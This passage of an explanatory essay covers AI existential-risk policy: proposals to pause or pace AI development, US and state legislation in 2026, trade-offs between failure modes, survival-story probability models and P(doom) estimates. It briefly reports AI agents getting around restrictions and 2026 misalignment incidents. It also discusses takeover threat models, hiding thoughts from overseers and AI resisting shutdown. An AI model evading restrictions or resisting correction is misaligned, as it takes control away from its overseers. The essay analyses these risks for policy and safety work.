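A delay could also become permanent. If people could have built superintelligence safely but never did, that might itself be an existential catastrophe. Hardly anyone recommends a permanent delay. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom. But a ban without conditions for ending it could outlast the reasons for it, because people would blame officials for lifting it too early but not for the cures it prevented.

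Other dangers would continue during a delay. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and argues that as alignment research reduces the risk from AI, waiting longer must eventually become more dangerous than going ahead. He guesses that that point is decades away rather than centuries.

Enforcement would also become more intrusive. An AI that needs a vast data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, and inspectors would then have to watch every laboratory instead of a few sites. *Introducing Plan A* gives this as one reason to finish within a few decades, since stopping the trend entirely could require authoritarian measures.

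Plan S would face the problem sooner. In the scenario's version, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that a taboo would probably not be enough, and predicts "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance" and constant disputes about which research is forbidden. A government could also use this surveillance to search every computer for illegal opinions.

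### What is law and what is only proposed

The measures under discussion in the United States are much more modest than Plan A. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. The signatories did not say when anyone should use these tools.

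Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

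A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four such generations of AI a year, however fast its research became. That would prevent the ever-shorter generations that the most extreme intelligence explosions require. But it would give researchers little time to find out whether a model was safe, and Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment. Amodei also has critics who want less regulation. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

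The suspicion is understandable, given the confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Amodei's November plan, as written, goes further than the bill.

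Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should restrain its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He suggests that American companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks research and training now take about half. He guesses that this change would slow progress by 25–50%. He thinks Chinese companies would slow down too, because they copy so much from American ones. He admits he has not worked the idea out in detail.

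Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (both 2026) describe the laws that states have already passed. At the beginning of December 2026, the position was this:

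| Measure | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 |
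| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | No binding federal safety standards beyond the shared provisions |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The state laws make companies disclose more, but they don't limit the speed of development. Of the three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to doing so. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. If the shortest forecasts are right, AI may already have automated AI research by then.

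The US government can sometimes stop a release without a new law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but explicitly created no licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. But blocking a release does not stop a company from using the model internally to build its successor. Amodei's waiting period and Plan A's ban on intelligence explosions are meant to control that internal use.

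Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature.

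## Why escaping one failure can lead into another

A measure against one of these failures usually affects the others. For example, if a government moves all advanced AI research into a single guarded project, it ends the race between its own companies and makes models harder to steal, but it also makes it much easier for the people who run the project to seize power.

The table compares six common proposals. "Less" and "more" mean a measure makes a failure less or more likely, "both" means it has effects in both directions, and a dash means it has no clear effect. The entries are judgements about the direction of each effect, not its size. A measure may greatly reduce one danger while slightly increasing another.

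| Measure | AI takeover | Seizure of power | Destructive discoveries | Conflict between states | Gradual disempowerment | Costs of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central project | Less | More | Less | Both | – | – |
| Openly shared models | Both | Less | More | Both | – | Less |
| Strict secrecy | Both | More | Less | More | – | – |
| Mass surveillance | Less | More | Less | – | More | – |
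| A long pause | Less | Both | Less | Both | Both | More |
| Faster development by one side | More | More | Both | More | More | Less |

Some entries are marked "both" because the same step could help or do harm. A national project could alarm a rival country, though a project run jointly with that country could reassure it. If developers share their models openly, many more scientists can check them for misalignment, but nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. A country that is ahead could use its lead to build new weapons or defences against them.

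None of the six measures clearly reduces the risk of gradual disempowerment. Most of them control who has powerful AI or how fast it improves, but people could lose their influence through ordinary, legal use of AI that is already on sale.

### Three conflicts

The hardest question is probably how many people should have access to powerful AI. If millions have it, a few may use it to make weapons. Restricting it to a dozen people reduces that risk, but they may use it to rule everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill want wide access to superintelligent advice that excludes particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. Companies can attempt this by running models on their own computers, where customers can't remove the safeguards. This protects people from terrorists better than from the company, which can still keep its best model for itself. A government could instead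 allow wide access and monitor how everyone uses it, but that would give the people doing the monitoring the power that wide access was supposed to spread.

Making AI obedient creates a similar problem. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity may do so itself if it is misaligned, and the people who control it can use it to do so if it is aligned. Developers could train it to refuse to help anyone seize power, but it would then have to recognise when someone was trying to. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what an AI should do if its instructions are to obey both the American Constitution and the President, and the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. It is unclear how sure the AI should be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

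An AI that hardly ever refuses is useful to someone plotting to seize power, but one that acts on its own judgement whenever it disagrees is no longer under human control, and its judgement may be bad. A reasonable compromise is an AI that can decline a task but never resists shutdown or retraining. Its refusal would stop a president who can only give it orders, but not one who can also have it retrained to obey.

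Preventing accidents can also make it harder to stop AI development. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody halts AI research. Ten years later, a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

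In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say people should be ready to turn an accident or near miss into a ban, though they stress that they don't want anyone to cause accidents. They also see some reason to make companies pay for damage afterwards rather than license models in advance, because licensing prevents more accidents. Allowing more accidents is a mistake unless one would very probably lead to a lasting ban, and recent experience gives little reason to expect one. After the misalignment incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training, but no government banned AI research. It makes more sense to investigate near misses thoroughly and publish the results, because that can alarm people without anyone being killed.

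Two of those critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that sudden mass unemployment could also build support for a ban, in which case fast automation might be safer than slow. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in a whole field. Their closest example is New Jersey, which still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol under a law inspired by worries about jobs. They add that angry American workers have little influence on Chinese policy, and that AI becomes harder to give up the more an economy depends on it.

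### How the risks combine

Take five failures: AI takeover, a seizure of power, a destructive discovery, a war between states and gradual disempowerment. Suppose that people have a 90% chance of avoiding each. If the five are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

Someone can be fairly optimistic about each danger and still think the chance of disaster is about 40%. For example, if there are five possible failures, each independent and with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is about 59%. That chance rises to 90% if the failures only ever happen all together, and falls to 50% if no two ever happen together.

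A measure that reduces one risk can raise the overall risk by increasing another. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 2% but doubles the chance of a seizure of power from 10% to 20%. If the five failures are independent and the other three stay at 10% each, the chance of avoiding all five falls from about 59% (0.9⁵) to about 57% (0.98 × 0.8 × 0.9³).

The failures would probably often occur together, because a government that is too slow to deal with one will probably be too slow to deal with the others. If each failure still has a 10% chance, this overlap raises the chance of avoiding them all. But one failure can also cause another. For instance, a race between states makes companies careless about alignment, which increases the risk of AI takeover.

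The five figures also leave out collapse through accumulated smaller harms, which Kasirzadeh (2024) describes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Such a collapse could happen without any of the five failures occurring in full.

### Counting ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues approach the problem from the other end and count the ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. They find four:

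- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems do have such destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

One success is enough. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the chance of doom is the product of four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the previous ones have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of beliefs. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds:

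| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, so moderate disagreements about each step produce an enormous disagreement about the total. The paper mistakenly gives 6,561 as the ratio of their chances of survival, but that ratio is about three.

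Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk of doom is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of doom below 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

The long period makes this confidence harder to justify, especially for oversight. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. Someone asking only about the next thirty years can reasonably be much more hopeful.

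Their definition of doom covers extinction, near-extinction, and AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people much of their personal freedom. Rule by a human dictator with perfectly obedient AI would also count as survival, so a low chance of doom on this definition doesn't imply a low chance of a coup.

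### Why the two methods disagree

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, notes that in most debates people assume humanity will carry on and ask what could end it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could save it. The arithmetic is much the same, because an argument for disaster also involves multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The methods differ in how they treat futures that nobody has thought of, which count as safe if we list disasters but as doomed if we list escapes.

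In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories a lower bound. He recommends using both. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is good advice, but the bounds are only as reliable as the guesses that go into them. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance of success when the true figure is 10% can get an "upper bound" that is far too low.

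Dung's example of a neglected escape is a world in which many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and use a simple model to show its appeal. If any AI has a 60% chance of being aligned (a figure invented here for illustration), a single superintelligence gives people a 60% chance of survival. In a large population of superintelligences, about 60% would be aligned, and if they all bargained peacefully, people could be sure of survival and about 60% of the resources. But the systems might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill people before the others could react.

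Cappelen and colleagues also accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, your friend will seldom stay away for a reason you missed. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because people have a lot of experience with parties and none with superintelligence.

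### Barriers that fail together

In an analysis from autumn 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki list six barriers that would all have to fail before a catastrophe became permanent: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. They give no probabilities, but if each barrier had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, all six would fail about 1.6% of the time. If a single cause could make them all fail together, the figure could be as high as 50%.

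It is alarming if different protections tend to fail in the same futures, even though the same overlap among disasters would be reassuring. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a catastrophe may also be the ones people need to recover from it. An AI system that helped to design the tests, run the monitoring and advise the government would be a more direct common cause of failure.

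Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, considers one possible failure, a catastrophe within a couple of weeks of superintelligence appearing. For this to happen, the AI must already have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, use it to gain control over something destructive, and misuse that control immediately. Preventing any of these steps would prevent the fast catastrophe, but slower ones would still be possible. If the AI needs a new physical technology, the main obstacle is the time that experiments take.

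Luuk also simulated digital work, in which a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required outside authorisation, it was only 2.8 times as fast. The simulation assumes that the agent waits for permission, but OpenAI's agents found ways around many restrictions. Luuk recommends restricting what AI systems can do and what they can find out, rather than how intelligent they are. This would block some routes to disaster, but someone would have to keep the information secret.

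### Leaving the rest to aligned superintelligence

One view is that there is no point in preparing for other problems now because, if people solved alignment, they could ask a superintelligence to solve the rest, and it would soon do the work far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree with this for some problems. They think that searching for new drugs by hand makes little difference if AI will soon search much faster, and that most work on nanotechnology can wait.

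One main argument against leaving other problems for a superintelligence to solve is that some will arrive before it does. People could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company. This is probably easier than an AI takeover, because the AI would be helping people who already had some power. Others could not then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it.

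Other problems have to be settled well before they arise. The United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of everything, so both sides could gain from such a deal, but only while neither knows who will win.

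Space is a good example. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the sun's output, so a country or company that claimed resources elsewhere in the solar system could come to dominate everyone else without attacking anybody. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from it. Other star systems may be easy to defend, in which case the first settlers could keep them indefinitely.

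Moorhouse and MacAskill expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly sixty years. They suggest a temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the solar system, so that people could consult a superintelligence before sending any. This is a clever use of delay, because people lose almost nothing by waiting while nobody can send the probes anyway.

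Digital minds, meaning AI systems that may have experiences or interests of their own, are a harder case. Nobody knows what would make an AI conscious. An AI's own statements would be poor evidence of whether it has feelings, because companies have reason to build companions that seem to have them and to train AI workers to deny having any or to say they like serving people. Early laws could affect vast numbers of these minds for a long time.

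Deciding what rights AI systems should have also affects the other failures. If AI systems could own property and earn wages, people might lose influence faster, and AI systems that tried to take over would start from a stronger position. But systems that could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive anyone. Giving every copy of a system a vote would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest. A superintelligence could help people think about these questions, but both it and its owner would have a stake in the answer.

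Readers who think an AI takeover is very likely reply that this risk outweighs all the others. Rules for space and digital minds will be useless if people lose control, and most of them are unnecessary for now if preventing that means not building superintelligence at all. This is a strong argument for putting most of the effort into preventing a takeover, but other work still has some value. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% should value the other work about a ninth as much as someone who puts it at 10%, if they agree about everything else. That may still be enough to justify having a few good lawyers work on a space treaty, since hardly anyone is doing it.

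### Estimates of the total risk

"P(doom)" is the term people in the field use for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts it at about 50% in his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Later that October, EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reported that Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the risk over ten years at one in three. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a lower estimate from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In November, Paul Christiano described a "high risk" of takeover within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto.

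These figures are not answers to the same question. The table adds two others for comparison:

| Who | What happens | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people | Open, but decided by actions over the next 2 to 10 years | About 50% |
| Alex Turner | AI kills humanity | 10 years | One in three |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About a decade | Over 10% |
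| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | 3 years | "High", without a figure |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | At least 5% |
| Richard Yetter Chappell | Existential catastrophe from any cause | This century | About 1% |

Christiano's estimate includes takeovers that people survive, so he could agree with Hubinger about extinction and still give a higher estimate. Estimates also depend on what forecasters expect people to do. Daniel Kokotajlo's is much lower if governments adopt Plan A, and Turner said of his that "it depends on what we do next".

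Much of the remaining disagreement is about alignment. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. On the pessimistic side, 14 chains from 12 speakers led from AI with the wrong goals to the end of humanity, and six chains from four speakers relied on the difference in intelligence between AI and humans. The more common argument includes the claim that most possible goals leave no room for people. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how much training improves the odds that an AI's goals will leave room for them.

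Irving also bases his 50% figure on how many fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved, though he claims no precision. Unresolved debates alone don't imply 50%, because the risk also depends on how many of them would have to turn out badly. With four independent open questions, each with an even chance of a bad answer, the risk is about 6% if disaster requires four bad answers and about 94% if it requires only one. Irving does give a reason to expect a risk nearer the high end. He says that an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone (hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents), and that companies train for abilities very close to these.

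Tim Harford is sceptical of anyone who makes up a number to sum up all these considerations. His suspicion is fair, but some decisions don't require an estimate of the total risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He had worried more about climate change and did not know how worried to be about AI. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, argues that the work would be worth doing even if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points. This holds whether the total risk is 10% or 50%, as long as the work achieves that reduction.
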